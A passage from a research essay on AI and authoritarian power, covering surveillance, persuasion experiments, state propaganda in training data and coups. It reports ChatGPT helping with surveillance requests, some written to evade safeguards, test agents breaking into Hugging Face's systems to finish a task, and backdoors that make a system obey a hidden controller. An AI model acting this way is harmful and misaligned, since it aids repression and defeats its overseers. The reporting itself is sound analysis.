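|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |
| Match a Reddit user across film forums, using only opinions about films | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

People who wrote more were much easier to find. In the film test, with a looser standard of 90 percent correct guesses, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had mentioned one film on both sides and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The match rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At the same standard, the system matched 68 percent of LinkedIn profiles among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. By extending the trend, the researchers estimate a rate of about 27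 percent among 100 million candidates, far more than they tested.

These rates are probably too high for a careful dissident, because someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that the system would be no more likely to identify the wrong person. The method also adds little at home for many governments. Xu describes Chinese police identifying people who posted sensitive material by matching internet addresses with population registers. The new method matters more when the writer uses a foreign platform that won't hand over its records, or when a government wants to identify thousands of minor critics whom it would never have paid an investigator to find.

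AI might also reduce the technical skill a government needs for surveillance. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 surveillance-related requests to the public web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 and judged every answer by hand. The chatbot gave substantive help with 73 requests, including 33 of the 55 in plain language and 40 of the 55 written to get past its safeguards. It helped with 80 percent of the requests about planning surveillance infrastructure, but only 44 percent of those about disinformation and censorship, where it refused most often.

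The requests were not a representative sample, and some of them, such as designing a face-recognition system for several cameras, have ordinary commercial uses. Hussain's results matter more for a small police force or a poor country's interior ministry than for a large intelligence service, which employs engineers who already know how to build such things. The results also suggest that a company's refusal to sell surveillance tools to its government, the issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, offers limited protection if an ordinary chatbot will help build them. Companies can still catch some users afterwards. Hussain cites OpenAI's ban in February 2025 on accounts that it linked to China and that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests on social media.

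### Face recognition and unrest in China

It is harder to tell whether surveillance AI reduces opposition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to find out. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, political demands and threats such as boycotts. It compares these with the contracts that police and other security agencies signed with face-recognition firms, drawn from 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019.

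The economists first found that unrest led to more purchases of police AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), these purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They had barely risen before the unrest. But something else, such as a local economic shock, could have caused both the unrest and the spending. To address this, the economists used the weather, because storms and rain affect whether people gather in the street but give the police no other obvious reason to buy face recognition. When they counted only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

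It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether weather that usually brings people out had a weaker effect in places that had already bought more police AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

Unrest = a × (AI bought earlier) + b × (favourable weather) + c × (favourable weather × AI bought earlier) + other factors

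A negative value of *c* means that AI weakens the link between weather and unrest. The estimates were about 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*, so a one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

Prefectures did not get AI at random, so better-run or more repressive ones might have had less unrest anyway. The economists found that AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies outside the security services had no clear effect on unrest, which makes good local government a less likely explanation. A history of unrest didn't change the weather's effect either. These checks make the result believable, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The main estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level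 in the simplest version, though it reaches the 5 percent level with some of the added controls. The measure of unrest also comes from news reports in a censored country. The results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, but police with better tools may have become better at keeping incidents out of the news.

A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs, which fits the idea that software replaces people who do surveillance. Firms that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49 percent more software within two years, including products for ordinary customers, and became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression therefore funded better technology, which could make later repression easier.

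Police use face recognition mainly to identify who is present. It can deter people from joining a crowd and help officers find those who do, but it can't reveal what people are planning at home. The data also predate capable language models. AI that reads private messages might have a larger effect, because police could use it to catch organisers before anyone reached the street. It might equally add little where cameras and informers have already frightened people into staying home.

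Fewer protests also don't necessarily mean a longer-lasting government. Most of these incidents were local and never threatened the Communist Party's rule, and Beraja and colleagues say they don't credit AI with most of China's political stability. Across countries, governments that rely more on digital repression tend to last longer, but nobody has established that the repression is the cause.

China's police didn't need a monopoly on AI to get these results. The economists counted 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms, and local governments bought from many of them. Sania and colleagues similarly conclude that authoritarian uses of AI don't depend on highly capable models. Sole control of frontier AI might still let a state go further.

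### False alarms

A system that searches for a very rare kind of person will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a government wants to find 3,000 plotters among 330 million people, and its AI flags 99 percent of plotters and clears 99 percent of everyone else. It would catch 2,970 plotters. It would also flag 1 percent of the 329,997,000 innocent people, or about 3.3 million, so only about one flagged person in 1,100 would be a plotter.

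The usual remedy is to test the flagged people again. If each new test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the others, the share of people still flagged by mistake would fall quickly.

| People flagged by | Real plotters | Innocent people | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2,970 | 3,299,970 | 0.09% |
| Two tests | 2,940 | 33,000 | 8% |
| Three tests | 2,911 | 330 | 90% |

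AI makes it cheap to take a second look at each suspect. An officer who spent one day on each of the 3.3 million suspects would need about 15,000 working years. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, AI agents could look into all of them for between $3 million and $13 million. But the second model's mistakes would not be independent of the first's. Both models would probably flag a novelist researching bombs, or an exile's cousin who calls abroad every night, for the same reasons.

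In a study of a version of this problem, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one anonymous account in 10,000 had a match in their data, their system could still find 9 percent of the matches, with 90 percent of its guesses correct. That accuracy requires wrong guesses on no more than roughly one in a million of the accounts without a match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, the sample is too small to rule out an error rate hundreds of times higher, at which most of the system's guesses would be wrong.

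A democratic police force that knocked on the doors of 3.3 million innocent people would soon face lawsuits and angry voters. A repressive state might care much less. Sania and colleagues report that authorities in Xinjiang treated arbitrary signs, such as facial expressions, as indicators of criminality. They also describe Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people in Gaza as military targets. It reportedly had a 10 percent error rate, and analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verified that targets met legal criteria. Wartime targeting abroad differs from policing at home, but the reports show that human review may offer little protection when reviewers are rushed and don't suffer the consequences of mistakes.

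A state can also make false alarms cheaper by doing less to each suspect. Jailing 3.3 million people would be enormously expensive, but blocking their train tickets for a week would not. Another option is to widen its definition of an enemy. If it counts 3 million discontented citizens as targets instead of 3,000 plotters, almost half the people flagged by the same 99 percent test will be actual targets.

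Even so, rulers have selfish reasons to care about accuracy. Xu notes that indiscriminate repression damages the economy and can provoke the revolt it is meant to prevent. It also weakens the incentive to obey, because people who expect punishment whatever they do gain little by staying quiet. A government can ignore these problems more easily when it targets a small minority, as in Xinjiang, than when the victims are a random 1 percent of the population, including some of its own officials and their families.

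### What frightened people hide

In Xu's account, dictators can't tell radicals from people who are merely dissatisfied, because citizens who fear punishment pretend to be loyal. Since a ruler can't arrest only the radicals, he has to buy general goodwill with welfare, schools and hospitals, so that the merely dissatisfied have less reason to join them. Better surveillance lets him identify the radicals and spend less on everyone else.

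To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties that received parts of the Golden Shield Project early with counties that received them later. Local spending on public security rose about 4 to 12 percent more in counties that had completed the first phase than in others, depending on the statistical method. The second phase added street cameras, and the number of political prisoners nearly doubled in the counties that piloted them, relative to other counties. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were unusually common. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in the early counties, as the theory predicts.

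Most of this surveillance used databases and ordinary cameras, so it is better evidence about what information does for a ruler than about what AI does. Beraja and colleagues found that AI let police departments hire fewer people, but the rise in security spending suggests that total spending may not fall. A government that can identify more opponents may decide to pursue more of them and spend the savings on that.

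The advantage may not last. By 2017 the number of political prisoners in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu can't tell whether this is because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide from the system. If people were hiding, the dictator's original problem would return. People who know that a model reads every message will write with the model in mind. A government that trains its systems on those messages, or uses those systems to gauge public opinion, will overestimate the public's loyalty.

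Protests also give rulers information. Some scholars think the Chinese government tolerates press reports of local unrest because they reveal which local officials are failing. If the police prevent every protest, the government loses that information. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses an economic model to compare how much technology helps protesters and governments. It finds that governments may benefit more because they can repress people before a movement forms. Such early repression would make a ruler safer from the opponents he can identify, but he wouldn't learn why they oppose him.

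East Germany provides the best evidence of how pervasive surveillance harms a society. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared regions with different numbers of Stasi spies, including places on either side of administrative borders, to separate the effect of spying from other local differences. After reunification, people in places where the Stasi had had more spies trusted each other and institutions less. These places also had lower incomes, more unemployment and fewer self-employed people. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, adds that fewer people voted there, and that the Stasi had not simply sent more spies to regions that were historically more liberal or more productive.

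AI surveillance might do less damage to trust between neighbours, because it doesn't need to recruit them as informers. There is less reason to expect it to spare trust in institutions. A ruler may not care about harm that appears decades later, but distrust can also reduce the tax revenue he needs while he is still in power, because people who distrust each other are less likely to start businesses or do deals with strangers.

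The East German government collapsed in 1989 despite the Stasi's many informers. Dwarkesh attributes the fall to border guards who refused to shoot people crossing the Berlin Wall. Better information about the crowd would not have saved the government, because it needed guards who would obey. Dwarkesh's larger fear is that AI will eventually supply such guards.

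## How well does AI persuade, and what have states done with it?

A government that can identify its opponents still has to arrest, bribe or tolerate them. Changing their minds would take fewer resources, and AI could help in four ways. It makes articles, images and videos cheaper to produce. It can argue with people individually. It can run many fake accounts that pose as separate people and push the same message. And whoever controls a popular chatbot can shape its answers to millions of users who aren't looking for propaganda.

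Researchers have carefully measured how well AI persuades people in one-to-one arguments. The evidence on false articles and accounts comes mostly from leaks and company investigations, which show much more about what governments produced than about whom they convinced.

### Conversations that change opinions

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are in a 2025 *Science* paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

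Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points. Talking with GPT-4o shifted opinion 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Their American studies were smaller, and small studies can easily miss a three-point difference.

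Opinions about famous politicians move less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. Lin's team ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 participants, and Scientific American reported larger effects there. In Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, probably because most voters had not yet made up their minds about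 psychedelics, as they had about Trump.

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The chatbots' much larger effects can't be compared directly with that estimate, because they measure shifts in support on a 100-point scale rather than changes in vote choice. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump.

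### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

None of this shows that a government would gain by replacing its human propagandists. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in three experiments with 4,055 people. Participants had text conversations about ten British policy questions with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

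| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool also let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Still, none of the 275 online workers and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who were initially opposed, 48 percent of those who talked with the AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

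The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage might therefore shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words instantly. The researchers also stopped everyone from pasting text, so a campaign office with a file of prepared answers might do better than the debaters.

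Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is the longest follow-up so far, and it suggests that one conversation has a small but real lasting effect.

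Rulers usually care more about what people do than what they think. In the same project, an AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence above the control group's, and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

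Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. A mixture of all the techniques got the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

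That result suggests that a government might gain more from persuasive AI by turning passive supporters into active ones than by converting its critics en masse, which is the usual fear. But signing a petition takes little effort and carries little risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about riskier acts, such as joining a militia or informing on a neighbour.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

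Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied several features of their models to find out which ones mattered.

| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more compute in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Letting a second model pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
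| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

The system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on tens of thousands of earlier conversations, predicted which reply would change the reader's opinion most, and the system sent that one. This method made a small open model that can run on modest hardware at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government with sole access to the biggest models would therefore have only a modest advantage in persuasion over anyone with an open model and some skill.

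The small gain from tailoring messages is also surprising, given how much people worry about targeted propaganda. It suggests that surveillance files would help a government choose whom to approach more than what to tell them. But the experiments used only people's stated opinions and a few facts such as age and party. A secret police file might hold better material, including material for blackmail, though blackmail is not persuasion in the same sense.

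Facts helped because they gave the model more to say, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When they told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in a typical conversation.

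The falsehoods were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A government would gain little by having its chatbots lie when the truth served equally well, but it would also lose little by having them lie when the truth was inconvenient. In the experiment with the debaters, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

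### What governments have done so far

An influence operation has to produce material, get people to see it and then change what they believe. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, and most of the public evidence is about producing material.

The best-documented case of AI raising propaganda output is DCWeekly.org, a website in a Russian-backed network that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared its articles from before and after its operators adopted generative AI. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site doubled its output while its articles stayed as persuasive as before, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. AI clearly saved the operators work, but the increase in output doesn't show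 how many readers changed their minds. Another long-running Kremlin campaign used AI to create false news sites and failed to reach a significant audience, as CyberScoop reported in *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience*.

False accounts persuade differently from a single chatbot, by making a view look widely shared. Older automated accounts were often easy to spot because they repeated the same text. With a language model, an operator can give each account its own history and style and have it reply to whoever answers. The experiments described above tested one chatbot talking to one person, so they provide little evidence about whether many false accounts that agree with each other would be more convincing.

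The fullest description of such a system comes from 399 pages of leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Beijing company spun off from an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They describe its main product, the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The company had built profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who found the documents, described propaganda campaigns far more lifelike than earlier ones.

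The evidence linking GoLaxy to the Chinese state comes partly from the company itself, which claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military, according to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026). The reporter Iain Thomson noted that GoLaxy told the New York Times that the reports about it were misinformation and that its products mainly used open-source data. A company's internal papers are good evidence of what it built or hoped to sell, but weak evidence that it changed what anyone in Taiwan or Washington believed.

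AI developers can see another part of this activity because some operators use their products. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that OpenAI found China-linked users asking ChatGPT when to post for the most engagement and requesting code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing Anthropic's September 2026 threat report among other sources, write that political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. If so, operators have begun to use the technique that worked best in experiments. But developers can't see how audiences react to what these users produce, and they can't see the activity of operators who run open-weight models on their own machines.

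The US military has run covert campaigns too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. It is unknown how many Filipinos refused a vaccine because of the campaign, which began before capable chatbots existed and needed no AI. The Intercept reported the same year that American special operations forces were looking for technology to generate convincing online personas. This shows interest in using AI for this purpose, but not that anyone used it.

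These governments did not need a monopoly on AI. In China, private firms supply many of the tools, and the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit companies as a structural part of the country's censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Politicians elsewhere have adopted the same tools. *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley, 2026) found that the use of AI propaganda varied across Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey.

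### Changing what chatbots say

A government can influence chatbots that it neither owns nor regulates, because language models learn from text that developers collect from the web. Many independent publishers have made their articles harder to collect, while state media usually offer theirs for free.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They searched for long passages that matched the wording of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched, or 1.64 percent, which is around 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24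 percent matched, depending on the name. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for traces of it. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, which suggests those phrases were in their training data.

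The team tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model. Almost 80 percent of the time, a version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

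The same pattern appears in commercial chatbots. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, with both translated into one language. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. The study also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, chatbots tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English.

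The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and languages differ in many ways besides censorship. The percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference in tone counts the same as calling a dictatorship a democracy. The researchers also did not test whether users changed their opinions. The experiment with Llama provides the causal evidence that the comparisons lack, but it used a smaller model trained differently from commercial ones.

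Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been mostly unintentional, because Chinese officials wrote the articles for human readers. Russia may be attempting it on purpose. The Pravda network, a group of websites that began appearing in 2023, republishes huge numbers of pro-Kremlin stories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes this as an effort to feed AI models. In an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Ordinary users would see such claims far less often, because they mostly ask about other things than the auditors did.

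Direct orders, like China's rules for public chatbots, are quicker and more exact than state text in training data, because a regulator can forbid a particular answer and punish a company that gives it. Waight and colleagues note that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the answers closely matched the government's political preferences. But an order binds only companies that the government can punish, and users who know about it can discount the answers. State text in training data can reach foreign models too, and users can't see where a claim came from, but the government gives up control over which answers change and when.

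Developers can bias a chatbot's answers without any government involvement. xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a specific political topic. Users noticed because the change was clumsy, but a chatbot that argued slightly less well for one side would be much harder to catch. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

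### Why effects outside the laboratory are probably smaller

In the experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a political conversation, and nobody argued the other side. Most people would close the window. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the effect of a message on a whole population depends on how many people see it as well as on how convincing it is. In its simplest form:

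Average change in opinion = share of people reached × average change in each of them

If 1 percent of a country's adults had a conversation like those in the experiment with the debaters, and each changed by 12.9 points, the national average would move by about 0.13 points. Several months later, if 1.9 points of each person's change remained, the average would still be shifted by about 0.02 points. Reaching 10 percent of adults would multiply both figures by ten. These estimates may be too high, because the people most willing to discuss politics with a chatbot might also have the firmest opinions, but even a small shift can decide a close election.

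*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a similar case from people's habits. More propaganda does not give people more time to read it, and the paper predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news. It also predicts that AI will reinforce existing behaviour more than it changes how people understand politics.

In an election, both sides can use the same models, so their effects should partly cancel out, although a side with more money or better data could still gain. People can also learn to be suspicious. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of 3,208 Americans a warning of a few sentences before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. It explained that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning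 cut the change in opinion by about 48 percent. Also telling them which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference. Someone has to deliver such a warning, though, and the experiments do not show how long the protection lasts.

### What a monopolist could change

Nobody has tested persuasion by a government that controls every chatbot its citizens can use, so what follows is inference from the evidence above.

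Participants in the experiments heard from a single source and nobody argued against it, much as might happen under a monopoly. The results are therefore a poor guide to an American election and a somewhat better guide to a country where the government has silenced other voices. A monopolist could block foreign chatbots, forbid domestic ones to argue against it and punish anyone who published a warning like Orchinik and Rand's. It would have more trouble controlling what people say in private and the open-weight models already on their computers.

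It could also reach far more people. Citizens who would never choose to debate politics with an AI might still need one to file their taxes, help with homework or book a doctor's appointment, and the government could add political content to those conversations. Getting people's attention would still be hard, since they could skim that content.

The largest unknown is the effect of repeated conversations. If each one produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, one conversation a week would move a person from one end of a 100-point scale to the other in about a year. That is implausible, so the effect must level off, but no experiment has found where. A government might not need to keep shifting opinion further, because it could maintain the effect by repeating the conversation before the last one wore off.

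Trust is harder for a ruler to control. Earlier studies cited by Orchinik and Rand found that people who distrust AI are less easily persuaded by it, and knowing that a chatbot belongs to the government gives people a reason to distrust it. A ruler therefore has a reason to prefer the loosest form of monopoly, a quiet veto over what private companies' chatbots may argue. Users would still see familiar brands and would have less reason for suspicion than if a ministry ran the service.

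Some beliefs would be hard to change in any case, because people can check them against their own experience. The experiments mostly concerned policies on which reasonable people disagree and few have first-hand knowledge. A chatbot might convince people that a distant war is just, but it would have a harder time convincing them that food is cheap when they know what they pay for it.

Most of these gains come from controlling how people get information, rather than from having the most capable model. A government with a decent open model and no competition could probably persuade more people than one with the best model and a free press. Restricting frontier AI to a single government matters for persuasion mainly if that government can also keep everyone else's models away from its public.

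Even then, the ruler would struggle to know whether the persuasion had worked. Participants in the experiments could safely disagree with a chatbot, but people who hide their opinions from the police would hide them from the chatbot too.

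## Why might a monopoly be worse than many holders?

Surveillance and persuasion can tell a ruler whom to arrest and make the arrests more popular, but somebody still has to carry them out. The argument that a monopoly is worse than other arrangements starts from that dependence and has three steps:

1. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and informers who could refuse. Obedient AI removes that need.
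2. A monopoly also removes the rivals who could expose the ruler, outcompete him or resist him.
3. Whoever controls the strongest AI can use it to stop others from obtaining it, so the monopoly lasts.

A government could stop depending on human soldiers and still face rivals, or it could have no rivals for a few years and then lose its lead. We therefore need to assess separately whether it depends on soldiers, whether it has rivals, and whether its lead would last.

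### Orders that nobody refuses

One night in 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at a Soviet early-warning station, saw his sensors report five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not alerting his superiors. Dwarkesh groups him with the East German border guards as people whose refusal to follow orders averted a disaster. A machine built to follow protocol would have passed the warning on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI can allow this kind of disobedience, and predicts that arms races will push commanders to replace human operators anyway, because machines are faster and possibly cheaper.

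Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies need people to carry out repression, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he extends this worry to democracies, where a drone army could obey unlawful orders that professionally trained humans would be more likely to question. A dictator also needs a coalition to run the state and prevent uprisings, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but he would not need one if AI that followed his commands could do the work. He would then have little reason to share money or power with anyone.

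History only partly supports this step, because human refusal has been an unreliable check. The economist Bryan Caplan points out in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death. Many officials carried out those policies. Refusal has mattered most in a crisis, when a few guards or officers could decide the outcome. Obedient AI would remove a check that usually fails but occasionally brings down a government.

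AI might also be less obedient than the argument assumes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contends that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they can't punish it or inspire it with loyalty, honour or sacrifice. But developers train models to follow instructions rather than relying on fear or patriotism. This training works well enough to make the models useful, but it is unreliable enough that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Cheating to finish a task isn't a sign of conscience, and an agent that does it might shoot protesters without hesitation. Unreliable AI would still give the public some protection, because a ruler who distrusted it would keep people in charge of it, and those people could refuse. But Dwarkesh notes that success in making AI follow instructions would produce an army of extremely obedient workers.

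Replacing people will also take time. Dwarkesh expects AI to make up 99 percent of the workforce, including soldiers and police, within 20 years, but Amodei acknowledges that even the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. Offices can be slower to change than armies. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that used a model to detect fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. A ruler who wants to replace his officials with AI has to rely on those same officials to do it, and they have every reason to delay.

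### Coups with very few people

A coup normally needs many participants, and any of them can give it away. If each has a 1 percent chance of informing the authorities, independently of the others, a plot that needs 300 people stays secret about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and one that needs 10 about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰). Real plotters choose people they trust, so the true figures would differ, but AI that replaced most of the participants would make a plot much easier to hide.

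In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that one person might eventually direct millions of superintelligent systems, all helping that person seize power. A leader with exclusive access could also use older methods to dismantle a democracy gradually and without military force, with AI helping to plan political strategy, write propaganda and look for legal weaknesses in the constitution.

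Someone other than the person officially in charge could stage a coup. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses the term "snap coup" for a sudden takeover by whoever controls a superintelligent system. An engineer or a hacker could prepare one by inserting a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes the system obey someone else when triggered. Automated armies would make this more rewarding, because a cyberattack on one could give the attacker control of its weapons instead of just disabling them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a group outside the state might build its own automated force.

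A monopoly makes these plots easier in one respect. If a single system runs the army, the police and the ministries, a plotter needs only one backdoor. With several suppliers, the plotter has to corrupt several systems or hope that the others don't detect the plot. That protection disappears if all the suppliers build on the same underlying model. But having more holders also gives more people the means to attempt a plot.

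Nobody has staged an AI-enabled coup, and the most dramatic scenarios assume automated armies and superintelligent systems that do not yet exist, though a gradual takeover would require much less. A plotter would also have to trust the AI with enormous power, and would have few loyal people left to help take it back if the system turned out to have other aims.

### Rivals and succession

Caplan's chapter is the most detailed attempt to work out how long total control could last. He distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly everything, from ordinary authoritarian ones, which have often been durable. Hitler fell only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened under successors who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming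 to private hands, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms.

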